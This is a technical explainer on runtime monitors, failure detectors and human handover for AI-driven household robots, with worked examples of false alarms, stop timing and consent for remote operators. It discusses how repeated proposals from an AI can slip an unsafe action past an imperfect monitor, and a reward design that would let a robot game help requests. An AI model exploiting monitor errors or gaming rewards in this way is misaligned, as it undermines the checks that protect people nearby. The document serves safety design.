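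Nesti and colleagues built this arrangement on their rover. A neural network steered it along a 20-metre corridor while the monitor used only the LiDAR. The monitor capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was in the outermost of three zones around it, and at 1 metre per second when an obstacle was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the innermost zone, the monitor stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one LiDAR cycle of 0.1 seconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor. These were individual runs, so they show that the design can work but don't measure how often it fails.

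The team also made the zones at the rover's sides smaller, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. Many home hallways are narrower.

A Simplex design protects people only while its monitor and fallback controller are running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating-system crash can disable both along with everything else. One remedy in *S3A* is to put them on a separate chip. Nesti and colleagues used a single board, with software isolating the safety side from the rest of the system and no internet access on the safety side. A single board saves space and power, but its failure would stop both sides, so the brakes should engage automatically when the monitor's signal disappears.

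#### Later versions

It is hard to prove in advance that a walking robot's fallback controller will always work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system is running. A kitchen robot, for example, might take its next step only if the monitor has already found a safe way to stop after that step. Hobbs and colleagues describe another variant that changes the AI's command to the nearest safe one instead of switching controllers. This makes the motion smoother but takes more computing power.

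*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to large AI models. The model may propose movements, but it can control the motors only if the monitor approves.

Large models create a new difficulty for monitors because they can propose another movement whenever one is rejected. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. Repeated attempts are enough to cause this, even if the AI isn't malicious. They propose that the monitor work out the whole set of safe movements before the AI chooses from it, and that engineers measure how often that set wrongly includes an unsafe one.

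### Slowing down, pausing and retreating

A robot often doesn't need to stop completely. When a person is nearby but not yet in danger, it can slow down and continue its chore, since halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. When its sensors disagree, it can pause to take another reading. If its position is the problem, for example because its arm is over a hot hob or pressing against someone, it can retreat, provided the path behind it is clear. If none of these resolves the problem, or a sensor the robot depends on has failed, the fallback controller should bring the robot to its safe state and keep it there until someone resets it.

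The robot also needs a rule for returning to normal speed. If it speeds up as soon as a reading looks safe, someone standing at the edge of a zone could make it switch back and forth several times a second. It could instead slow down when a person comes within 1.5 metres and speed up only once they are more than 2 metres away.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested in simulation whether a milder response works better than stopping and starting again. They saved the robot's complete state at regular points during a task, then replayed the task from each point with different responses. One AI model failed in 66 runs. In 14 of these, carrying on from at least one saved point without intervening would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, sometimes set down its load, and pulled back, raised that number to 34.

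Using the recovery instead of a full restart also cut the overhead of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. But the recovery did not always help. With a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the number of failures with a promising recovery point fell from 51 to 41 out of 87. A maker therefore has to test the recovery on its own robot before relying on it.

### How failure detectors for robot AI work

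Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into short sequences of movements. The model produces long lists of internal numbers, called features, as it works. *SAFE* reports that features from failing runs resembled each other even across different tasks. It describes a small neural network, trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures, that turns the features into a failure score. This detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

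*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its most consistent version gives a high score when the camera images and joint positions look unlike those in successful runs. Nobody has to stage failures or anticipate them all, which is an advantage in a home. But this method applies the unfamiliar-scene trigger to failure detection, and it has the same weakness.

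*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector that also reads the AI's features. The team trained it on the moments before each failure and left out what came afterwards, so that it would learn to recognise the lead-up to a dropped cup rather than the dropped cup itself. It also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp, which could help the robot choose between retrying, stopping and asking for help.

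#### Setting the threshold

The maker must choose a threshold at which the score triggers a stop. Conformal prediction is one way to choose it from past successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and used the largest as the threshold. If a new successful run is the same kind of run as the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold and triggers a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

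More generally, the maker arranges the highest scores from *n* successful runs in ascending order and takes number

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up,

where *α* is the false-alarm rate the maker will accept. With 99 runs and a 5% rate, the threshold is the 95th score. A rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 successful runs.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal task, for example as the gripper closes, so many detectors use a threshold that changes over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes how to set it. One group of successful runs gives the average score at each moment, and a second group shows how far above that average a successful run can go. The threshold is the average plus that margin.

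#### What the guarantee assumes

The 5% is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. With only 19 runs, about one set in seven would give a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 10%. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector could meet it and still miss every failure.

The bigger problem is the assumption that new runs resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs together would make no statistical difference. A new rug, evening light or a software update can make the assumption false. Xu and colleagues set thresholds with familiar towels on a real robot, then gave it a crumpled towel or one in a new colour. Most of their detectors became far too cautious, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new setting worked better, but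 a family would have to supervise and label those runs before the detector was much use.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found a similar gap in simulation. They set the threshold of a SAFE-style detector for a 5% false alarm rate, but the rate was 26.5% on tasks the detector had not seen before. *SAFECAST* (2026) alters scenes during training and calibration to reduce such errors.

Podolinsky and colleagues set targets for both false alarms and failures caught in time. Their method gives no threshold if none meets both targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the target. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of the tests that had produced a threshold, though two older methods met it in at most 21%.

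#### Detection rates and warning times

The last row of the table describes a much simpler monitor from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, which measures the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre.

| Detector | Robots and tasks | Failures detected | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Three AI models in simulation; a real arm on 13 tasks | On new simulated tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 78% of the time | Depend on the threshold | In two examples on the real arm, the alarm came after it froze or dropped the object |
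| FAIL-Detect | Four simulated tasks; towel folding and spill cleaning on a real two-armed robot | About 74% balanced accuracy on the real robot | Part of the balanced accuracy | On average, before a successful run would have ended |
| VLA-TuG | 228 simulated tasks and 8 real ones | On the real robot, 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones | Average over rates from 0 to 40% | Only alarms no later than the start of the failure count |
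| Progress timer | Two AI models in simulation | 88% and 52% | About 7% for both | On average, at steps 133 and 129 of 220 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect's 74% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several scoring methods. VLA-TuG's 26% is only six points above the 20% that a detector would reach by raising alarms at random at the start of each run. These detectors are promising for familiar tasks, but their results on new tasks are not good enough for a home robot that has to work in kitchens its maker has never seen.

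Warning time alone can mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can appear fast by raising an alarm immediately on every run. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares alarms with when the failure began, and also records when a robot recovers by itself, because some apparent failures need no intervention.

Even a correct alarm may come too late. For the first AI model, the progress timer raised its alarm at step 133 on average, but among failures that the scripted recovery could still rescue, the median last good chance to do so was at step 64. The timer's delay is only part of the reason, since many of these failures became hard to rescue very early. The test ran entirely in simulation, and every failure was a robot running out of time, so it did not measure how much warning the timer would give before a spill or a collision.

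### Why 2% can mean four false stops a day

Suppose a robot performs a million steps, such as picking up a cup, and one in 1,000 fails. A monitor that catches 95% of failures and wrongly stops 2% of good steps would catch 950 of the 1,000 failures. It would also stop 19,980 of the 999,000 good steps, which is about 21 false stops for each correct one.

A robot that takes 200 steps a day would make about four false stops a day and one true stop every five days. Only about one stop in 22 would be justified, so to the family the robot would seem to keep stopping for no reason.

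Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how far a user can trust an alarm. In their tests, at least 58% to 71% of alarms would be real. The share is this high only because failures were common in those tests. If the robot were more reliable, a smaller share of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

People may switch off a monitor that stops the machine needlessly. The closest evidence comes from F-16 fighter jets, which have a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". During a study of its development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. This was only one pilot's opinion, and a sudden climb in a jet is far more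 alarming than a household robot pausing. But pilots also have more reason to keep their system on than a family has to keep a monitor that interrupts them four times a day.

A second signal can help. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The table shows the results over 100 days, in which the robot takes 20,000 steps and fails 20 times.

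| Arrangement | Failures stopped | Failures missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 19 | 1 | 400 |
| Stop only when both detectors agree | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Slow down on the first detector's alarm, stop if the second agrees | 18, and 1 slowed | 1 | 8, and 392 needless slowdowns |
| Owner switches the monitor off | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Requiring both detectors to agree before the machine stops cuts false stops by a factor of 50 but doubles the missed failures. Slowing down first avoids most of that loss of protection. If each needless slowdown delays the machine by five seconds, the total is about 20 seconds a day, which most people would hardly notice.

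This estimate assumes that the two detectors make errors independently, which may not be true. If glare or clutter that fools the first detector also fools the other one half the time, there would still be 200 false stops in 100 days. A camera and a force sensor are therefore a better pair than two detectors that use the same AI's features. Simple limits should not require a second detector to agree. If the arm presses too hard on someone, the force sensor should stop it without waiting for the camera.

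Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false stops are worth accepting. In their simulations, 11% to 14% of runs failed, and even a detector that caught every failure immediately could wrongly stop no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the restarts outweighed the benefit of stopping early. If one run in 1,000 failed, their formula would allow false stops in only about 0.02% of successful runs. However, the formula counts only time and restarts, not the harm a failure does. A family should accept many more false stops if a failure means a pan of hot oil falling on a child, and far fewer if it means a badly folded shirt, which is a good reason to set a different threshold for each task.

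The F-16 system lets pilots choose between two levels of protection or turn it off, and they trusted it more because they could turn it off. Similarly, a home robot could let its owner make the learned monitor less sensitive while the robot folds laundry, but keep the force and distance limits fixed.

### Whether a learned monitor may carry a safety function

The best argument for letting a learned monitor perform a safety function is that simple sensors can't detect some dangers. A distance sensor can't detect that a child is about to pull on a tablecloth with a hot pan on it. If only learned software can, a safety system that excludes such software won't protect against that danger.

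Nesti and colleagues kept learned components out of the rover's safety path because their reliability is hard to establish. They also excluded the camera, since lighting and perspective can distort its images, and relied on the LiDAR's direct distance measurements. This choice was easy for a rover that only has to avoid obstacles, but a robot that cooks faces dangers that a LiDAR can't measure.

In the F-16 case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steered the aircraft and the system still provably prevented collisions. The proof relied on separate checks of what the networks were about to do, so it supports putting a checked monitor around a learned controller. It provides little evidence about whether the monitor itself can be learned.

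SAFE and VLA-TuG also aren't independent of the AI they monitor. Both read its features, so they may share its mistakes. They can still use those features to detect some failures after which the AI keeps going, such as a missed grasp. This is useful evidence that they can catch clumsy handling, but it doesn't show that they would notice if the AI misidentified a person.

The failure rate is a problem too, as it was for the safe-stoppability monitor. At four hours' work a day, the monitor in the example misses 2,500 failures per million hours, far above the limit for performance level d. Most of the missed failures would be harmless, such as a dropped sock, but nobody has shown that nearly all would be. Better training will reduce the number, but the maker would still need evidence from homes unlike those in the training data, which calibration on past runs can't provide.

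A learned monitor can still be useful even if the robot's safety doesn't depend on it. The maker can allow it to slow or stop the robot, but not to cancel a simpler monitor's stop or raise a speed limit. If it then misses a hazard, the family is no worse off than without it, provided they don't take more risks because they trust it. The safe-stoppability monitor already has a supporting role, since its current purpose is to warn a human operator, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*.

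False stops are still a problem, especially on two-legged robots. If a product is acceptably safe only when its learned monitor works, the maker should change the product.

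## Handing control to a person and resuming the task

Stopping a robot leaves its chore unfinished. If a kitchen robot stops because the counter has no room for the pan it is carrying, someone has to clear a space, guide its arm or take the pan. The robot needs a way to signal that it needs help, pass control to a person and resume the task later, even if the kitchen has changed.

### When to stop and when to ask

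A robot should stop if continuing could hurt someone before a person has time to answer its question. For example, a robot that is cooking has to stop at once if a child runs toward the pan, and leave any questions for later. A robot should ask when it can wait safely but lacks information, skill or permission, such as when it doesn't know which of two cups to fetch.

The designer can compare how long the robot can safely stay in its current state with how long a person may take to respond. Gao and colleagues say that, as a general rule, a robot needs a safe waiting behaviour if the handover could take longer than the remaining safety margin. They add that an alert alone does not establish safety.

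A robot doesn't need to stop or ask a person for help after every failure, and many can be handled without either. If it fails to pick up a sock, for example, it can try again as long as another attempt can't do more harm than the first.

### The steps of a handover

1. The robot moves to a state it can hold until someone answers. If it is carrying a hot pan, it should put the pan down if it can.
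2. It says what went wrong and what it needs, both aloud and on the owner's phone. "I can't find a clear space for this hot pan" is more useful than an error code.
3. It shows the scene with live images and adds what a camera can't show, such as the weight in the gripper.
4. One person accepts control, and the robot announces this to everyone nearby. Opening a notification doesn't count as accepting.
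5. The safety controller limits that person's commands just as it limits the AI's. They can't raise the force limit or enter a forbidden room, and anyone nearby can still stop the robot.
6. If nobody accepts within a set time, the robot moves to the next-best safe state it can reach and tries another person. It doesn't resume the chore just because time has run out.

After helping, a person must hand control back and tell the robot what has changed. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, tested this in a mock home where two robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish. One robot picked up the rubbish and the other carried it away. When the first robot failed to find or grasp an item, the language model planning its work could retry or call a remote operator, which paused the planning. The operator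 then steered the robot and described in ordinary words what they had done, and the model planned the next step from that description.

Without the description, the plan could be out of date even after a successful rescue. The robots collected more rubbish with help on request than on their own. They collected almost as much of the easy rubbish as when a person steered throughout, but the gap was larger for hard items such as crumpled paper. This was a small case study, and the developers were allowed to return the robots to their starting positions after a collision, which families won't have developers there to do.

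### How a robot decides to ask

The simplest way to decide when a robot should ask for help is a fixed rule. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline rule in which a robot exploring tunnels raises an alert if it moves less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds. The rule is easy to understand, but it does not account for whether the robot is about to free itself or whether anyone could help.

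#### ThriftyDAgger

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has a robot ask for help when its situation is new or when it is likely to fail. To measure newness, it trains several versions of the robot's controller on different samples of human demonstrations. If the versions produce very different movements, the robot is probably in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover. A separate network estimates the chance of completing the task, and the risk of failure is one minus that estimate. The risk estimate catches moments that are familiar but delicate, such as threading a ring over a peg.

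The person helping sets a budget for the robot's requests for help, for example 1% of its time steps. The method then sets the thresholds for newness and risk so that only 1% of past states exceeded each one. In one simulated task, the robot asked for help at about 1.9% of steps, because newness and risk each triggered requests at roughly 1% of steps.

The robot takes back control only when its proposed movement is close to the person's and the estimated risk is below the median of past states. This stricter rule makes it less likely to take over and then ask for help again a moment later.

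Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the helper as

*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*),

where *C* is the number of interruptions, *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and *I* is the length of each intervention. In their tests with one robot, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the helper 1.35 times per attempt and needed 21.3 human actions in total. An older method, SafeDAgger, interrupted 4 times and needed 19.5 actions. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden whenever switching costs more than about 0.7 of a step. Someone who has to dry their hands and find a headset loses far more than that.

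Ten people each supervised three simulated robots threading rings over pegs. Between the robots' requests for help, they played a memory card game. Under SafeDAgger, a robot asks for help when its movement probably differs from what a person would do. LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for returning control to the robot. In the last arrangement, participants had no card game and watched all three robots, stepping in when they chose.

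| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average idle time of robots, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| Person watches constantly | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game | Not reported |

Constant watching took all of the participants' attention and produced little more than half as many completed tasks as ThriftyDAgger. This supports letting the robot ask for help, at least when one person looks after several machines, though the evidence is modest because the study had only ten participants and one simulated task.

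A single robot succeeded in all 20 test attempts when help was available, compared with 73 out of 100 without help. Gao and colleagues calculate that 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. They also point out that ThriftyDAgger estimates the risk of failing the task, not of hurting someone.

#### KnowNo

*ThriftyDAgger* deals with difficult movements, but a robot may also need help when its owner's request is ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) addresses this problem with a method called KnowNo. Suppose the owner asks for "the cup" when there are two on the table. A language model gives the blue cup a score of 0.55, the white cup 0.35, a glass 0.06 and "none of these" 0.04. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, both cups remain, so the robot asks which one the owner wants. If only one option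 remains, the robot acts on it.

KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, as many failure detectors do, but here the guarantee is about how often the correct action is among the remaining options. If the maker accepts an error rate of 10%, it should be there for about 90% of new instructions, on average, provided they resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

Gao and colleagues note that finishing the task also depends on the person answering correctly and the robot acting on the answer successfully. For example, a robot may ask which pan to fetch, get the right answer and still spill the oil.

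### What newer methods have achieved

Recent work has mostly tried to reduce how many questions the robot asks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options remain after the threshold is applied, and it asked for help less often than the methods it was compared with.

Jiang and colleagues instead used 134 simulated exploration runs to train the robot to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how useful a person's help would be. In simulation and with real users, the robot explored more efficiently and raised fewer needless alerts, and it supported beginners better without making experts perform worse. This approach is sensible for a home, where the only person available may be a young child.

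Their training rewards would need to change, though, because a robot earns a point for asking even if it gets no answer and remains stuck. That reward doesn't discourage a robot in an empty house from asking repeatedly.

Robots can also learn from the help they get. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), people corrected a robot in everyday language, for example by telling it to grasp a cup a little further to the left. Once the robot had a library of skills, it needed fewer corrections and succeeded just as often. People also noticed problems that its cameras had trouble detecting, such as a gripper releasing an object too far above a shelf.

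*LEAF* (2026) provides the best evidence that robots can solve more problems alone. It tested general AI models controlling robots on 120 cases. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 50.0% of cases on the first attempt and 86.7% within three. A household robot that attempted 20 equally difficult chores a day would ask for help about 10 times if it asked after its first failure, and two or three times if it asked only after its third. Repeated attempts are acceptable for low-risk chores such as handling socks, but a robot that has spilled hot oil shouldn't try twice more before asking for help.

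How a maker counts interruptions affects the success rate it reports. Figure counts a run as failed if a person has to step in for safety, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). This is a good rule, because otherwise an alert helper would make the robot look more capable than it is. By that measure, training on video of people raised the robot's success rate from 9% to 56% in 30 homes it had never seen. That's a large improvement, but a robot that fails 44% of the time will still need a lot of help.

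### Remote operators in the home

Fortune (2025) reported that 1X's NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal test. Token Runner quotes the operator as saying they were in another room of the same building, so the test showed little about how well NEO works over a long-distance connection.

1X offers expert help "at scheduled times", and owners can steer NEO themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a VR headset. Weave Robotics provides help while its laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, is working. If the robot can't handle a garment, a Weave specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds and then hands control back, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. The specialist sees through cameras on the robot's head and wrists.

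A scheduled appointment doesn't help a robot that gets stuck days earlier. Unless 1X also answers unscheduled requests, the owner has to be available to help. Isaac 0 can wait more easily because it has a fixed base, as New Atlas describes, and folds laundry on a table, so an unanswered request would probably leave a crumpled shirt at worst.

#### Consent and the right to refuse

NEO's owner uses an app to choose when an operator may take control and for which tasks, according to The Jerusalem Post. AINews reports a stricter rule, that the user must actively consent each time an expert connects. The stricter rule is better because someone who books a session days ahead can't know who will be in the room when it starts. Guests should be able to refuse too. The Slovenian site Računalniške novice reports that NEO's ear rings change colour during remote access, so guests can at least see when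 someone is connected.

It's less clear whether an owner can refuse remote operators altogether. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask buyers to agree that operators can look into their homes. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, a company statement says that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. That statement is about data use and doesn't explain how much the robot could do without operators. Whatever the terms, an owner who refuses should lose only convenience, so the robot must be able to reach its safe state without an operator.

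Neat's video-meeting equipment has a setting that requires someone in the room to approve a request for remote control. If nobody answers within 15 seconds, the device denies the request. A robot should also deny a request that nobody answers. But if someone switches off permission during a session on a Neat device, the session continues until the user ends it. A robot should instead begin a controlled stop as soon as someone withdraws permission.

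Privacy can conflict with safety. The Jerusalem Post says that NEO can blur people so that the operator can't see them. The operator still needs to know where they are, so the image should keep their outlines, and the robot's distance sensors should keep working normally. Noqta reports that owners can disable the cameras on Weave's mobile Isaac 1. If someone does so while an operator is steering, the robot should respond as it would to any lost sensor.

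#### Delays and dropped connections

A remote operator always sees video with some delay. If the video takes 0.15 seconds to arrive and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to return, a robot walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 42 centimetres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. At 0.2 metres per second, it covers 6 centimetres. The robot should therefore slow down as the delay grows, and its balance control and protective stops must run on board.

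Gao and colleagues recommend giving each batch of movements from an AI an expiry time, after which the robot must check it again or discard it. The same rule suits an operator's commands. If an instruction to lower the arm arrives two seconds late, someone may have put a hand on the counter in the meantime. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because a genuine message can still arrive late.

If the connection to the remote operator drops, the robot should make a controlled stop, use its own sensors to reach a state it can safely stay in, and announce that nobody is steering. The AI shouldn't complete a movement the operator left half finished, since it may not know what the operator intended. When the connection returns, the operator has to look at the scene and accept control again.

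#### One operator for several robots

Operators are expensive, so companies will want each one to serve many homes. The Robot Report suggests that 1X should present NEO as a way for people to work remotely, with fleets of robots in homes and hotels.

Suppose each robot asks for help once an hour, at random, and each request takes three minutes on average. In the standard model of a queue with one server, the average wait is

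*W* = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average length of a request and *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. With 10 robots, the operator is busy half the time and the average wait is three minutes. With 16 robots, it is 12 minutes. If each request took 30 seconds instead, the wait with 10 robots would be under three seconds, so Weave's brief corrections are much easier to share than a long cleaning session.

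Real requests won't always come at random, since a faulty software update could make hundreds of robots send them at once. The company should help a robot holding something hot before one that can't find a sock, and it shouldn't judge its service only by the average wait.

### Resuming after a stop

Gao and colleagues distinguish safe-state recovery, which removes the immediate hazard, from task recovery, which makes the goal achievable again, and task resumption, which continues the work. If a robot drops a jar of sauce while setting the table, standing still keeps it from tracking glass around the kitchen. Someone then has to sweep up the pieces and find another jar before the robot can finish setting the table.

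*Body and Soul* (2026) identifies recovery, or making the task possible again, as the bottleneck after an alert. It cites a 2026 study in which Soddy and colleagues predicted a robot's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success. An early warning is still useful for stopping the robot, but it may not help the robot finish the task.

#### What to check before a reset

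The person pressing the reset should check that nobody is within the robot's reach, behind it or underneath it. They should also find out why the robot stopped and deal with the cause, such as a wet floor. If the robot is holding something, they need to know whether the object is hot, sharp or about to slip. The robot can check that its sensors are giving fresh readings and that its joints and brakes respond correctly. It should make its first movements slowly.

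Cameras on a robot's head may not show a remote operator a toddler sitting behind its legs, so someone in the room should do the reset after an emergency stop. Remote resets are easier to justify for a machine like Isaac 0 if its cameras cover everything the arms can reach.

#### Why restarting the software isn't enough

Restarting a robot can clear a software fault, but it doesn't undo physical changes, such as a pan being moved off the stove. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested recovery in simulation, where they could restore both the robot and its surroundings to an earlier state. In a real kitchen, a saved copy can restore only the software.

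That copy may be wrong by the time the robot uses it. Suppose it records that the robot is holding a pan, but the father has since taken the pan and started chopping onions on the counter. If the robot continues from the saved plan, it may lower its empty gripper onto his hands. Gao and colleagues therefore call for observing the robot and its surroundings again before it reuses a plan. The robot should discard its queued movements, look at the scene and work out which steps remain.

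Restarting can also create a hazard. If the software that controls the gripper restarts with everything else, the robot may drop what it is holding. The robot should either put the object down before restarting or keep the gripping and balancing software running while the AI restarts.

### A hot pan and no answer for two minutes

1X's chief executive says that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Suppose another company's robot can. It has just lifted a pan of oil at 180°C off the hob when it finds the counter covered with shopping. Nobody is nearby, so it stops and asks for help.

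Waiting for the oil to cool would take too long. If the temperature difference between the oil and a 20°C kitchen shrinks by a factor of *e* every 30 minutes (an invented figure), the oil will still be at 170°C after two minutes and will take about 42 minutes to reach 60°C. A motor or software fault during that time could spill it, so the robot should put the pan down even if nobody answers. The times below are also illustrative.

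| Time since the stop | What the robot does if nobody has answered |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Holds the pan level, warns people aloud that it is hot and sends a request to the owner's phone |
| 20 seconds | Checks that the ring the pan came from is clear and switched off, then puts the pan back on it |
| 40 seconds | Lets go, moves its arms away and steps back, still warning that the pan is hot |
| 60 seconds | Contacts a second person, and a remote operator if the household allows it |
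| 2 minutes | Stays where it is with its warning light on, discards its queued movements and leaves the chore unfinished |

The robot doesn't need permission to put the pan back, because doing so is part of reaching a state in which it can wait. Gao and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that sets down a mug if it can safely reach a suitable surface. The robot should therefore choose a place to return the pan before lifting it, and check while carrying it that the place is still free.

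If someone has meanwhile put a kettle on that ring, the robot should look for another dry, heatproof surface. A wet sink is a bad choice because water makes hot oil spit, and so is the floor because a toddler could reach the pan. If no surface is suitable, the robot has to keep holding the pan and make its warning more urgent. If a child comes in, keeping the pan away from the child takes priority over finding somewhere to put it.

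Suppose the father comes back after ten minutes. The oil is still at about 135°C, so he needs the warning even though the pan is safely on the hob. He clears the counter, checks that nobody is near the robot and tells it to continue. The robot then has to look for the pan again, because he may have moved it.

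## Working out whether a person can intervene in time

A person can act as a safeguard only if they can react and the robot can stop before the harm happens. The father could take ten minutes to return to the hot pan because the robot had already put it down, but someone who sees a robot walking towards a toddler may have two seconds.

### The time budget

A stop that relies on a person has four steps. The person notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the control, and then the machine responds. The person can prevent the harm only if

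*n* + *d* + *r* + *m* < *h*,

where *n*, *d* and *r* are the times for noticing, deciding and reaching the control, *m* is the machine's response time, and *h* is the time from the first visible sign of danger to the injury. A robot moving at speed *v* travels up to *v* × (*n* + *d* + *r* + *m*) before it stands still. The true distance is slightly shorter, because the robot slows down during the last step.

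A robot might walk at 1.4 metres per second, NEO's listed speed, and need 1.1 seconds to respond, the worst case that Ding and colleagues give for the G1. If its owner takes 1.5 seconds to notice that something is wrong, half a second to decide and 3 seconds to open an app and press stop, the total delay is 6.1 seconds, in which the robot can travel 8.5 metres. If a sensor triggers the stop instead, the robot travels about 1.5 metres.

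The three human times are assumptions, and 3 seconds for the app is optimistic because it requires the owner to be holding an unlocked phone. The table changes one factor at a time to show which matters most.

| What changes | Total time in seconds | Distance in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Owner decides in half the time | 5.85 | 8.2 |
| Robot responds in half the time | 5.55 | 7.8 |
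| Owner holds a stop button and presses it in 0.3 seconds | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Owner is reading and looks up after 10 seconds | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Robot walks at 0.4 metres per second | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Sensor triggers the stop | 1.1 | 1.5 |

When the owner is already watching, the control makes the biggest difference of the three human steps. A handheld button shortens the distance the robot travels before stopping by 3.8 metres, while a robot that responds twice as fast shortens it by only 0.8 metres. When the owner isn't watching, noticing matters most because there is no upper limit on how long it can take. An owner who looks up after 10 seconds is probably too late with any control, and one in the garden may not notice at all.

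Lowering the robot's travel speed shortens the distance it covers during each step of the intervention, and the maker can do this without relying on anyone's reactions. It doesn't help if the robot is standing still and the danger comes from its arms, so the arms need a speed limit too.

### The distance in ISO 13855

Factory engineers make a similar calculation but leave human reactions out. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective equipment, sets how far a light curtain must be from a machine. The machine has to stop before a person who breaks the beams can reach it. The minimum distance is

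*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*,

where *K* is the person's approach speed, *T* is the total stopping time and *C* allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it.

According to Ding and colleagues, the standard sets *K* at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. They calculate *C* as eight times the amount by which the curtain's detection size exceeds 14 millimetres, so a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide adds about 13 centimetres to the minimum distance. With a 14-millimetre curtain, *C* is zero, and the minimum distance for a walking person and a stopping time of 1.1 seconds is 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres.

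That distance is enough only if the machine stays where it is. If the robot is also walking towards the person at 1.4 metres per second, their combined speed is 3 metres per second, and the gap closes by up to 3.3 metres before the robot stops. It would close by up to 3.9 metres in the 1.3 seconds that Ding and colleagues' slowest stop took after a lost connection. They limited this problem by fixing the robot's route and speed.

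Many kitchens don't have 3.3 metres of clear floor, so the designer can instead use the formula to find how fast the robot may walk when the gap is a given size. With 3 metres between the robot and a walking adult, the limit is 3/1.1 − 1.6, or about 1.1 metres per second. With 2 metres, it is only about 0.2 metres per second. A slower robot may also stop sooner, in which case the limit would be a little higher.

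A child running towards the robot at an assumed 3 metres per second covers 3.3 metres in 1.1 seconds, and the robot covers another 1.5 metres. If they start 2 metres apart, slowing the robot's walk cannot prevent a collision, because the child reaches the robot before it has finished stopping. The robot therefore has to be safe to run into, with weak arms, soft surfaces and nothing hot or sharp in its hands when children are around.

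The formula also assumes that engineers know where the person will appear. In a factory, a light curtain marks that boundary. At home, a child can crawl out from behind a sofa half a metre from the robot, and the robot's sensors can't detect the child while the sofa is in the way.

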